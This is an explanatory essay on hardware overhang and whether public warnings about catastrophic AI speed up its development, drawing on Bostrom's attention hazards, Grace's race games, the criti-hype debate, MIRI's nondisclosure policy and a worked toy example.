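# Hardware Overhang and Whether Warnings About AI Speed Up Its Development

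## What a hardware overhang is and how attention can be a hazard

A hardware overhang occurs when the available computing hardware could support much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than anyone has yet built with it. Developers lack only the right software, or the belief that such software is within reach. AI forecasters have used the term since at least 2010, mainly to explain why progress might come in a sudden jump.

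Many researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If the hardware for such an AI already exists, the warning may add to the danger, because everyone with access to that hardware learns that it could be used to build something very powerful. People disagree about whether warnings have this effect. The claim combines the overhang, a concept from AI forecasting, with the attention hazard, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on harmful knowledge.

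### How AI capability grows

Developers train a modern AI system by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data on specialised chips. Researchers measure this work in arithmetic operations and call it compute, a word they also use for the chips. A developer who wants a more capable system can spend more money on compute or wait for better chips, since the amount of compute a fixed sum buys (price-performance) rises every year. Researchers can also improve the methods so that the same compute produces a more capable system, which is called algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts data as another driver of capability.

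The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) splits this growth into a yearly increase of about 1.4 times in the compute a dollar buys and about 3.6 times in spending (5 divided by 1.4). Better methods also make each operation about 2.8 times as valuable each year. A leading developer therefore has the equivalent of fourteen times as much compute every year, and improving chips contribute the least to that growth. More recent estimates are similar. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses 1.37 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses about 1.3 and 3, with compute spending growing 3.7-fold. The figure for algorithms is the least certain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

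These sources of growth can advance at different rates because they have different limits. Spending depends on what executives and investors believe, and it can multiply within a year. Chips improve only as fast as the manufacturing industry can advance. Methods depend on new ideas, which arrive unpredictably. If ideas stall while chips and budgets grow, hardware accumulates before the software that could use it exists. A developer may also know how to build a powerful system but be unable to afford it, if ideas advance faster than chips and budgets.

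In practice, progress in hardware and progress in software also reinforce each other. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, described four links between them. Faster hardware improves the performance of existing algorithms, for instance by allowing larger neural networks and data sets. New software lets developers spread one job over many more machines. Either a more efficient algorithm or a faster chip can speed up the same task. Cheaper hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms faster.

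*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found an even closer connection. It attributed 88% of the total efficiency gain it estimated (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. Such a change may help little on a small machine but a great deal on a large one. A published method could therefore look unremarkable for years because nobody had tried it at the scale that existing hardware would allow.

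Unlike higher spending, cheaper chips and better methods also lower the price of existing capabilities for everybody. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives yearly improvement factors of about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms. At those rates, the cost of training a system to a given level falls by a factor of nearly four each year. A system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $26 million a year later and less than $2 million after three years, so more organisations could afford to build it.

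### Three meanings of "overhang"

The term "hardware overhang" has no settled meaning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote on AI forecasting, complained in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) that researchers defined "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several ways, and that friends gave different answers when asked. He advised avoiding the term or defining it every time. Most of the uses that matter for the debate about warnings refer to one of three things: enough hardware to run many copies of an AI at once, an AI ability that nobody has noticed, or hardware that builds up during a pause in AI development.

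The many-copies meaning is the oldest. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for the first one is finished. If the owners of that hardware use it for AI, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does. In the opposite case, the software is finished before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

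The reasoning behind this goes back at least to an October 2010 talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, which Sandberg summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They asked what holds back human-level AI. If it is hardware, the first such AI will appear about as soon as somebody can afford a big enough machine. It will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware.

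Now suppose the obstacle is software. The necessary ideas come one after another, and adding people does not speed them up much. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand researchers working for one year likely cannot beat a thousand working for ten. Meanwhile, hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough. When the software finally works, its makers can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger versions. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement given above, the money that would pay for one copy at the start of a ten-year wait for software would pay for about 29 at the end. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if AI comes late, it will probably come abruptly, and Sandberg added that most groups would, almost by definition, fail to anticipate it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and then Bostrom, later took up the same idea.

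Training itself can also create this kind of surplus. If building an AI takes more compute than running it, the hardware can run many copies once training ends, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those guesses, the training hardware could have run about 1,250 copies.

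Andy Jones had something else in mind in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay of July 2020. For Jones, an overhang exists when people have had the ability to build transformative AI for quite some time and have not done it "because no-one's realised it's possible". (Transformative AI, as McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains the term, is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.)

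The example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just presented. Training it had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending, very roughly, $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. Jones thought the main obstacle was that executives regarded language processing as blue-sky research, and expected GPT-3 to change that within months.

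The slack in this example was mostly unspent money. Jones estimated that the chips behind GPT-3 came to about 1% of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would have taken roughly a whole quarter's sales, and several such projects at once could have exhausted the supply. So an overhang in this sense need not involve idle chips. Stein-Perlman made the related point that the useful quantities for forecasting are how much hardware a developer uses and how much it could use if it wanted, regardless of the world's total stock.

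Calling the hardware "sufficient" without naming the methods is also meaningless. The most common answer among Stein-Perlman's friends was that an overhang means sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. Someone replying to the post suggested asking instead whether developers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI on much less compute than the largest training runs use. The argument about warnings usually rests on a stronger assumption, that techniques already in print or widely understood would take a newcomer most or all of the way to human-level AI.

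The remaining meaning concerns a pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts measured an overhang by how far leading developers could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and the rules let them. Suppose a government forbids any training run larger than the largest so far, and lifts the ban after two years. If chips and money had kept accumulating at the pace that supported fivefold yearly growth, developers could go straight to a run 25 times as large. People disagree about whether developers would do so and how much capability they would gain.

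The case against warnings depends on there being an overhang in Jones's sense, meaning that people could build far more capable AI but hold back largely because they have not realized they could. GPT-3 removed that kind of obstacle by showing, with a working system, that something could be done. According to the argument, a warning can remove it too, even though it only states that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The many-copies meaning explains the fear, since whoever succeeded first might be able to run a great many powerful systems before anyone else had time to react. The argument does not depend on hardware building up during a pause.

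### How drawing attention can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information conveyed. A data hazard involves specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard involves a general idea that can be harmful even without such detail. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Bostrom observed that a demonstration alone can have a similar effect, because once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, someone is more likely to try to copy it and succeed.

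An attention hazard is the risk that comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already in the open literature and known to the listener.

There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search for the most effective one, and anyone who points to a few especially potent options shortens that search. Bostrom's example is defence against biological attack. If a country concentrates its public discussion on viruses, an adversary may infer that viral weapons are more promising than chemical weapons or conventional explosives. The more accurately the defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

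A hypothetical laboratory knows of a hundred research directions and can fund five. One of the hundred leads to something very powerful, but the laboratory doesn't know which, so choosing at random gives it a 5% chance of including that one. Well-informed people then spend a few years publicly worrying about ten of those directions, including the powerful one. If the laboratory now picks its five from those ten, its chance rises to 50%, even though nobody has given it any technical information. If it had already chosen the right direction, the warnings would have made no difference. The hazard of a warning therefore depends largely on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the warning.

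So "everyone knows this already" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Bostrom thought an idea already in the public domain could still do further harm, since each new discussion makes it more salient, and people judge an idea's merit partly by how much others talk about it. But trying to conceal an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

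Bostrom's viral-weapons case needs some adjustment to apply to AI, because it involves an enemy who wants to do damage. The people most likely to act on a warning about AI are companies and governments seeking profit or power, and they may not believe that any damage will follow. Bostrom's paper allows for this, since it also covers competitive situations in which one party's information hurts another without any ill intent.

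Bostrom considered only the harm done by true information, so a warning about AI is an attention hazard in the strict sense only to the extent that it is right about what AI could do. People who object to warnings on these grounds therefore share the warners' main belief, that AI could become dangerously powerful, but disagree with them about whether it is wise to say so in public.

Bostrom did not try to work out how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He raised the possibility that studying existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, might do more harm than good. He answered tentatively that "one likes to believe" such work reduces the risks on balance.

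Together, the two concepts lead to the claim that warnings speed up AI. If the hardware is available and the techniques are known, and developers hold back mainly because they have not recognised what the combination could do, then a public warning about powerful AI draws their attention to it. They start sooner and invest more, so the dangerous capability arrives earlier than it would have without the warning.

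## The case that warnings speed up development

A person can accept part of the claim that warnings speed up AI and reject the rest, so it helps to write the argument out as separate premises:

1. The hardware and the known techniques for a much more powerful AI already exist.
2. What developers and funders lack is the belief that such an AI is within reach, or a motive to build it.
3. Anyone who warns that AI could be dangerously powerful also implies that it could be powerful.
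4. Some of the people who hear the warning respond by building, either for gain or to keep the technology out of worse hands.
5. Their response moves capability forward more than the warning moves safety forward.

If the first four premises are true, warnings make powerful AI arrive sooner. Whether warnings also do more harm than good depends on the fifth.

### The premises one by one

Yudkowsky holds a strong form of the first premise. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes him as saying that "GPUs are everywhere" (graphics processing units are the chips developers use to train AI) and that people constantly improve and publish the algorithms. He expected that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. Yudkowsky was arguing that restraint by the leading companies would only buy time, but the same facts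 would also make a warning dangerous, since many of the people it persuaded could act on it.

If the hardware or the techniques do not exist yet, a warning can still speed up AI development, but the effect takes longer. A funder who takes the warning seriously must wait for factories to make more chips, or pay researchers to look for ideas they may not find. Other people then have years to notice and respond.

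The second premise was plausible for the executives Jones described in 2020, who had the money but not the belief. It is less plausible for people who already want to build AI, because a warning cannot give them a motive they already have. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had by then joined the AI company Anthropic, thought that too many people in AI want to race. He rejected the view that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. An engineer at a leading AI company may learn nothing from a warning that greatly impresses a minister or a wealthy investor who has never thought about AI.

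In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky described how the third and fourth premises work together. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI has two points to make: AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, and building it too hastily could be disastrous. The friend won't care about the second point without accepting the first, so the conversation starts there. But the first point is also easier to understand. The friend grasps that AI will be powerful, concludes that the right people should build it first, and goes to help them.

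Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but that he shouldn't give examples, so the evidence here is his word. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, because he thought their culture was particularly obsessed with staying ahead of other countries.

Some warnings about AI do not imply that it is powerful. Warnings that chatbots invent facts or that hiring software discriminates, for example, give nobody a reason to race to build it. The third premise also fails when the audience dismisses the subject as science fiction, though a warning that nobody believes does no good either.

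The fourth premise looks odd at first, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone seems to have every reason not to build it. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, could think of two reasons to build it anyway: the builders may think that somebody else will if they don't, or they may hope that an AI that doesn't kill them will make them immortal.

Grace examined the first of these reasons with some simple games. Two players each decide whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. In what Grace calls the suicide race, both players lose ten units if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to. In a third game, any building brings a 50% chance of that disaster, and if the players survive, they settle the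 arms race as before. The average payoffs to one player are then:

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, but this depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. If the other player holds back, building has a payoff of 9 − 20*p* and holding back has a payoff of 0, so building is better when *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building has a payoff of −1 − 10*p* and holding back has a payoff of −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. A warning that leaves both players believing the chance of disaster is 20% therefore leaves them in an arms race, but if it convinces them that the chance is 60%, each does best by copying the other.

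Grace made up these stakes, and human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of an AI project. Raising the loss from disaster to 100 units lowers the first threshold to about 8%. The second stays at 90%, because the model assumes that a second builder does not make disaster more likely, so a player who cannot prevent the disaster loses nothing extra by joining in. A warning can therefore convince people of the danger and still fail to stop them, if they remain sure that their rivals will go ahead. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) still held that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". If potential builders come to see it that way, the fourth premise fails and warnings have their intended effect.

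If only the fifth premise fails, warnings do speed up AI but are still worth giving. Karnofsky took roughly this position. He thought a world in which nobody had tried to raise awareness would be worse on balance, because although people might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, almost nobody would know about the risk or be working on it.

The fifth premise is hard to test, partly because the same work can both serve safety and speed up development. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early members of a movement that worried about AI, helped invent it as a safety technique. It also turned raw language models into helpful assistants, and so into products. The blogger concedes that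 this might have happened anyway.

### Fear and the race feeding each other

Some of the people who worry about AI think the influence runs in both directions. In 2023 Jan Kulveit, who had been talking about AI risk in the Czech media, wrote that the cluster of ideas around AI doom has, to some extent, "a symbiotic relationship with the race toward AGI memeplex". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, and a memeplex is a set of ideas that spread together.)

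Kulveit reasoned that visible progress makes doom easier to imagine, so a product such as ChatGPT probably did more to spread the worry than all the earlier campaigning. The worry may also speed up progress, because people who come to believe that AI will be immensely powerful, and that somebody is bound to build it, may feel that a careful person like themselves should be at the front. Kulveit offered this as one way of looking at the matter, without claiming it was the most useful.

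His line inspired *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* (2023), a forum post named after a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents. The post lists seven pieces of evidence that "doomerism", the belief that AI will very probably destroy humanity, helps accelerate AI and that faster AI in turn spreads doomerism. Three of them are the main support for the claim that doomerism speeds up AI. One is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, crediting Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI. The other two are suppositions that engineers who hear about AI doom may find the technology exciting or inevitable and go to work on it, and that funders may see a huge opportunity.

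The evidence that AI progress draws attention to the warnings is easier to check. Yudkowsky had been writing about doom for many years, but his article in *Time* and his TED talk came only after AI had advanced significantly. The post also points out that people who fear AI closely follow and discuss each new advance, and that ideas spread better when they have an opponent. Its author was confident of the individual facts but less sure that together they gave a true or useful picture. The author also noted that the loop could exist whether or not the predictions of doom are right.

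One reader summarized the mechanism in a joke. An entrepreneur is told that a machine smarter than humans could kill everyone and sees a business opportunity, because if the machine is strong enough to do that, "it is certainly also strong enough to make us billionaires". The entrepreneur then reasons that somebody else would build it anyway.

### Doom as advertising

Critics who think AI is unlikely to wipe anyone out have reached a similar conclusion, arguing that talk of doom advertises the product. They call this "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduces through the work of Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vice's journalists described criti-hype as a kind of technological doomerism and admitted that they were often fond of it themselves, so not only people with something to sell engage in it.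 Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against AI, defines it more narrowly as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology.

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in the magazine Undark in 2023 that warnings about AI speed up its development. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives had recently signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them sincere, but he wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that if AI might end human existence, the people making it must be doing something important, and a business that doesn't adopt it will fear being left behind. He expected governments to reason the same way and conclude that they had better not let China get there first.

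Others have since repeated the charge. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says that people who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), published in *Fortune* a few weeks later, makes much the same point.

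These critics accept that warnings attract money and that some people who hear them want to build AI, but most of them don't believe that an AI capable of killing everyone is within reach. They object to the wasted money and the neglect of damage AI already does, rather than to the risk of an earlier catastrophe. If they are right about the marketing but wrong about the danger, that money pays for the dangerous AI the warnings describe, and their argument becomes the overhang argument.

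The dispute over criti-hype is largely about motives, which matter little to whether warnings speed up AI development. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Both points are evidence against the warnings being a cynical sales trick, but they do not show that the warnings had no effect on investment, since an investor can respond to a sincere warning as readily as to an insincere one.

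Smith thinks warnings of doom are a terrible way to sell AI. He compares the AI companies to a salesman who says his microwave oven will leave the customer unable to work and might destroy the human race. He may be right about customers but wrong about investors, who are buying a share of whatever AI earns. Voters who hear the same warning may want AI banned.

The case histories don't establish whether warnings speed up development. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column from April 2026, recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release. When the company did release it, little happened except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building. The column's other example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in 2026 as too dangerous to distribute beyond a few vetted companies.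 But Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems, and any company that then wanted such a model might have been responding to this demonstrated ability, which did not depend on the warning. None of these critics compares investment after a warning with what it would have been without one.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the different accusation that talk of future catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and so protects companies from regulation. Lighter regulation could also let AI develop faster. But it would do so by helping companies already building AI, and would not require anyone to learn from a warning that AI could be powerful.

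Warnings can also lose their effect over time. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, feared that campaigners had won the public's attention too soon. The contributor thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, making political leaders harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. Several readers doubted this because they expected AI to go on doing impressive things, which would keep people concerned.

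This caution is about the benefits of warnings and does not assume that they speed up development. It still makes the fifth premise more plausible, because the money a warning attracts is put to use at once, while the political support it creates may have faded by the time anyone needs it. In October 2026, Jones made the predicted accusation, complaining that the technology industry had been raising alarms for years and that none of them had come to pass.

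### What believers did about it

People who accept the argument can stay quiet or choose their words and audiences more carefully. People have done both, although the best-known case of silence concerned research results. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, announced that it would no longer publish most of what it discovered. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, a result stayed inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop openly publishing all of its findings. OpenAI had also written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional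 publishing.

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explains the decision with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds in place of single numbers, lets a programmer see how large the error might be but does not make computers faster. If AI safety research yields ideas of that kind, everyone should have them. But it might also yield ideas like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind it had, so it preferred to delay publishing, perhaps for a very long time.

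A second reason for the policy was that some researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them pursue an idea first and worry about publishing it later. MIRI also thought its unfinished work was of little use to outsiders and that explaining it took time from research.

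MIRI expected this to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders and show donors what their money had bought. It also noted that leaking ideas mattered less if AGI was close, because existing research would then lead to AGI before anyone could use MIRI's ideas.

The policy dealt with what Bostrom calls idea hazards, but not with the attention hazard of public warnings. MIRI thought well-aimed outreach could be highly valuable and left it to others mainly because many people were already doing it. MIRI later turned towards public persuasion itself, and readers of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the new focus on policy and outreach.

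Karnofsky's precautions bear more directly on warnings. His series of essays argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he knew that readers might take this as a reason to race. He chose the title partly because a century is a dull time frame for the kind of people who worried him most. He discussed the danger of AI with goals of its own before how soon powerful AI might come, and he ended the series with a piece against rushing into action. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, because he thought people who came looking for the ideas would treat them with more care.

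He gave others similar advice. He had mixed feelings about people spreading only the message that AI is important and coming soon, or that it is dangerous in some unspecified way. He preferred the message that AI could harm the people who build it, since people who understand that have less reason to want to be first. In Grace's games, this means persuading people that the probability of disaster is high, whereas a vaguer warning might persuade them only that the prize is large.

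### A toy example

The following example uses invented numbers to work out how much a warning speeds things up.

Suppose a developer could build a dangerous AI with known techniques, but the compute would cost $160 million at today's prices, and nobody will pay more than $10 million. Suppose also that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, or improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which is close to the hardware estimates given earlier. The compute costs 16 times the available budget, so price-performance must double four times. If nothing else changes, the hardware becomes affordable after 4 × 2.5 = 10 years.

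Now a wealthy funder hears a warning, decides that a responsible group must build the AI first, and pays the $160 million today. The project starts ten years earlier than it could have on the old budget. This ten-year gain is the gross acceleration, the figure that comes to mind when someone says a warning launched an AI project.

But suppose commercial investors, who never heard the warning, would have paid for the same project in year 2 because AI products were starting to make money. The compute would have cost them about $92 million by then. The counterfactual acceleration from the funder's decision is therefore 2 years, not 10.

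Usually nobody knows what the investors would have done. If there was an even chance that they would have paid in year 2, and the developer would otherwise have had to wait until year 10, the expected acceleration is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 years. If the investors became interested only because of the warning, or because they saw the funder's project succeed, their money would not have come otherwise, and the acceleration is again ten years.

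Progress in methods shortens all these figures. The ten-year wait assumes that only the hardware improves. If methods also improve at the rates given earlier, the cost falls sixteenfold in about two years. The warning could then bring the project forward by at most about two years, even if no investor would otherwise have turned up.

A reply to *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* raises the same issue about OpenAI. Its writer was willing to assume that Yudkowsky played an important part in the company's creation, but was unsure that its work had been pivotal compared with what would have happened without it. The writer also expected people to pursue AI from then on for profit, power and status, whether or not anyone warned of doom.

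The same warning can also prompt safety work that makes up for some or all of the lost time. Suppose the project takes three years once funded, and 20 researchers are already working on making such an AI safe. Without the warning, investors fund the project in year 2, the AI is ready in year 5, and the researchers have done 20 × 5 = 100 years of work in total. With the warning, the AI is ready in year 3, and if the warning brings in no new researchers, the total is only 60 years.

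The warning must bring the field to at least 34 people to get back to 100 years of work. If it doubles the field to 40, they put in 120 years of work before the AI arrives, and the world is better prepared despite having less time. Someone who mistook the gross acceleration for the counterfactual one would compare this with the work done if nobody warned. The AI would then arrive in year 13, after the original 20 people had put in 260 years of work, so the warning would have to bring the field to 87 people to match that.

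These sums assume that the builder uses all the safety work, which it may not. In one of Grace's models, safety work by one side is worth only half as much to the other. If the builder gets half the value of the newcomers' work and the full value of everyone else's, the 40 researchers count as 30 and contribute 90 years of work, slightly less than there would have been without the warning.

The calculations also assume that many researchers can do in three years what fewer would do in five. Sandberg doubted this about AI research in general, and MIRI doubted it about its own field, where it believed that some confusions can't be resolved until others are. If safety depends on ideas that must be developed in sequence, two lost years are hard to make up, however many people the warning brings into the field.

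## The case that warnings change little, or slow development down

Two groups reject the conclusion that warnings speed up AI development. One thinks warnings hardly affect the pace, because much larger forces set it. The other thinks warnings matter a great deal, because people will slow AI down only if enough of them are afraid of it.

### Swamped by commerce

On the first view, companies would be building AI at about the same speed if nobody had warned about it. They expect to make money from it, and armed forces want it. Each working system also spurs imitators by proving that something can be done, which is known as the demonstration effect. A warning may inspire a few more people to build AI, but they add little to the many who would have built it anyway.

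The 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* sets out much of the reasoning in discussing whether safety researchers should publish what they learn about language models' abilities. Such findings are more useful to a developer than a bare warning, so if publishing them speeds up development only a little, a warning should speed it up even less.

According to the essay, many people already want to scale up AI as fast as they can, and they push hard enough to run short of compute and trained scientists. More enthusiasm can't quickly produce more of either. These people also work with the models every day, so they learn the least from anything published about them, while officials and other outsiders learn the most. The author thinks clear information affects policy more than it affects investment.

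The author also doubts that any single influence could matter as much as people claim. Progress depends on chips, talent, money, customers and ideas, and claims that one book or one product sped it up seem to add up to far more than 100% of the variation in its pace. Even ideas are hard to hold back, since several people independently discovered within two months of GPT-3's release that it could be made to reason in written steps.

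Speeding up AI now may also be partly offset by slower progress later, because money that arrives early leaves less room for rapid growth later. The author gives the example of a change that speeds AI up by one day now and slows it down by half a day later. The author guesses that, for technical safety work, a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, so the loss and the gain would cancel out. The author's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing this information are five to ten times the harm from the acceleration.

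These are one person's estimates, and they mostly concern people who are already building AI. The essay assumes that outsiders will respond mainly with policy, but a minister or investor new to the subject could also respond with money.

Developers may also keep building AI after a warning has convinced them that it is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Persuading such firms that AI is dangerous would neither start the race nor stop it. But the model also offers hope for restraint, because policies such as limits on resources or binding commitments can change the firms' incentives.

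If commerce and rivalry set the pace of AI development, investment should follow working products rather than alarming books. A product shows investors that something can be done, roughly what it costs and whether customers will pay, while a book warning of catastrophe gives them at most an argument that it can be done.

Microsoft's decision to invest heavily in AI fits this prediction. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which later became a court exhibit. He wrote that he had been highly dismissive of AI laboratories while they competed at "game-playing stunts", but changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language.

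Scott had looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft and become "very, very worried". Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a language model that Google had already had for at least six months before that. Scott also found Gmail's sentence autocomplete "scarily good". Nadella replied the same day that Scott's email explained why he wanted to go ahead. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, reported that the exchange eventually kick-started Microsoft's AI investment.

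Nothing in the published text of the email concerns the dangers of AI, although the court record blacks out long passages. The BERT episode also makes it less plausible that anyone with hardware and known techniques can build a model quickly. Microsoft had the template for BERT but still took half a year to build the model because its infrastructure was inadequate.

But the email doesn't rule out that warnings had an influence earlier. It was about OpenAI, and if warnings helped create that company, they also contributed to the demonstrations that later impressed Microsoft.

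Military rivalry can work the same way. Americans had heard about the Soviet Union's atomic bomb and its missile tests, but the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 alarmed them far more. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that greatly increased funding for science education.

Companies are already spending so much on AI that a warning seems unlikely to add much. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, mostly for AI, roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and puts the five companies' spending at $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend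 the $160 million for the project in the earlier toy example in about an hour and a half.

Investors' current worries are also commercial. International Business Times reports that investors have rewarded companies with clear AI revenue and punished those whose payoff looks further away. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest spenders to announce a cut within six months.

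These figures are for 2026, when one more convinced billionaire would hardly matter. They are weak evidence about the early 2010s, when far less money was going into AI and a single funder could have made a large difference.

The early years are therefore the best place to look for evidence against this view. It would be seriously weakened if a warning had led someone to pay for a decisive project when no product would have persuaded them and no one else was close to funding it. A surge in investment after an alarming book or letter, with no new product to explain it, would also count against the view. Such a surge is hard to identify after 2022 because impressive products and prominent warnings have arrived together. The view would also fail if a warning had slowed development by leading companies or governments to give up a profitable project.

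### How fear could lead to restraint

People who favour restraint think the commercial pressure is real but weaker than it looks. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made this case in the 2022 essay that contains the race games. At the time, many people who worried about AI treated slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. Grace thought this was a double standard, because they had spent years on the very ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman AI.

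Societies often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. Grace's examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Without any explicit agreement, countries have also largely avoided genetically modifying humans, although it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies.

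Some valuable technologies develop slowly even when nobody tries to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

The example also supports the opposing view, that warnings speed up development. If a published and very valuable discovery can go unused for eleven years, then drawing attention to a discovery can matter, and a warning might do that.

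Grace also thinks that people overestimate what coordination requires when they imagine a treaty that every country must sign and that each is tempted to break. If building a very powerful AI would probably kill its builder, accurate information could be enough to stop most people from trying. Almost everyone in the world avoids eating sand, for example, simply because they know it would do them no good.

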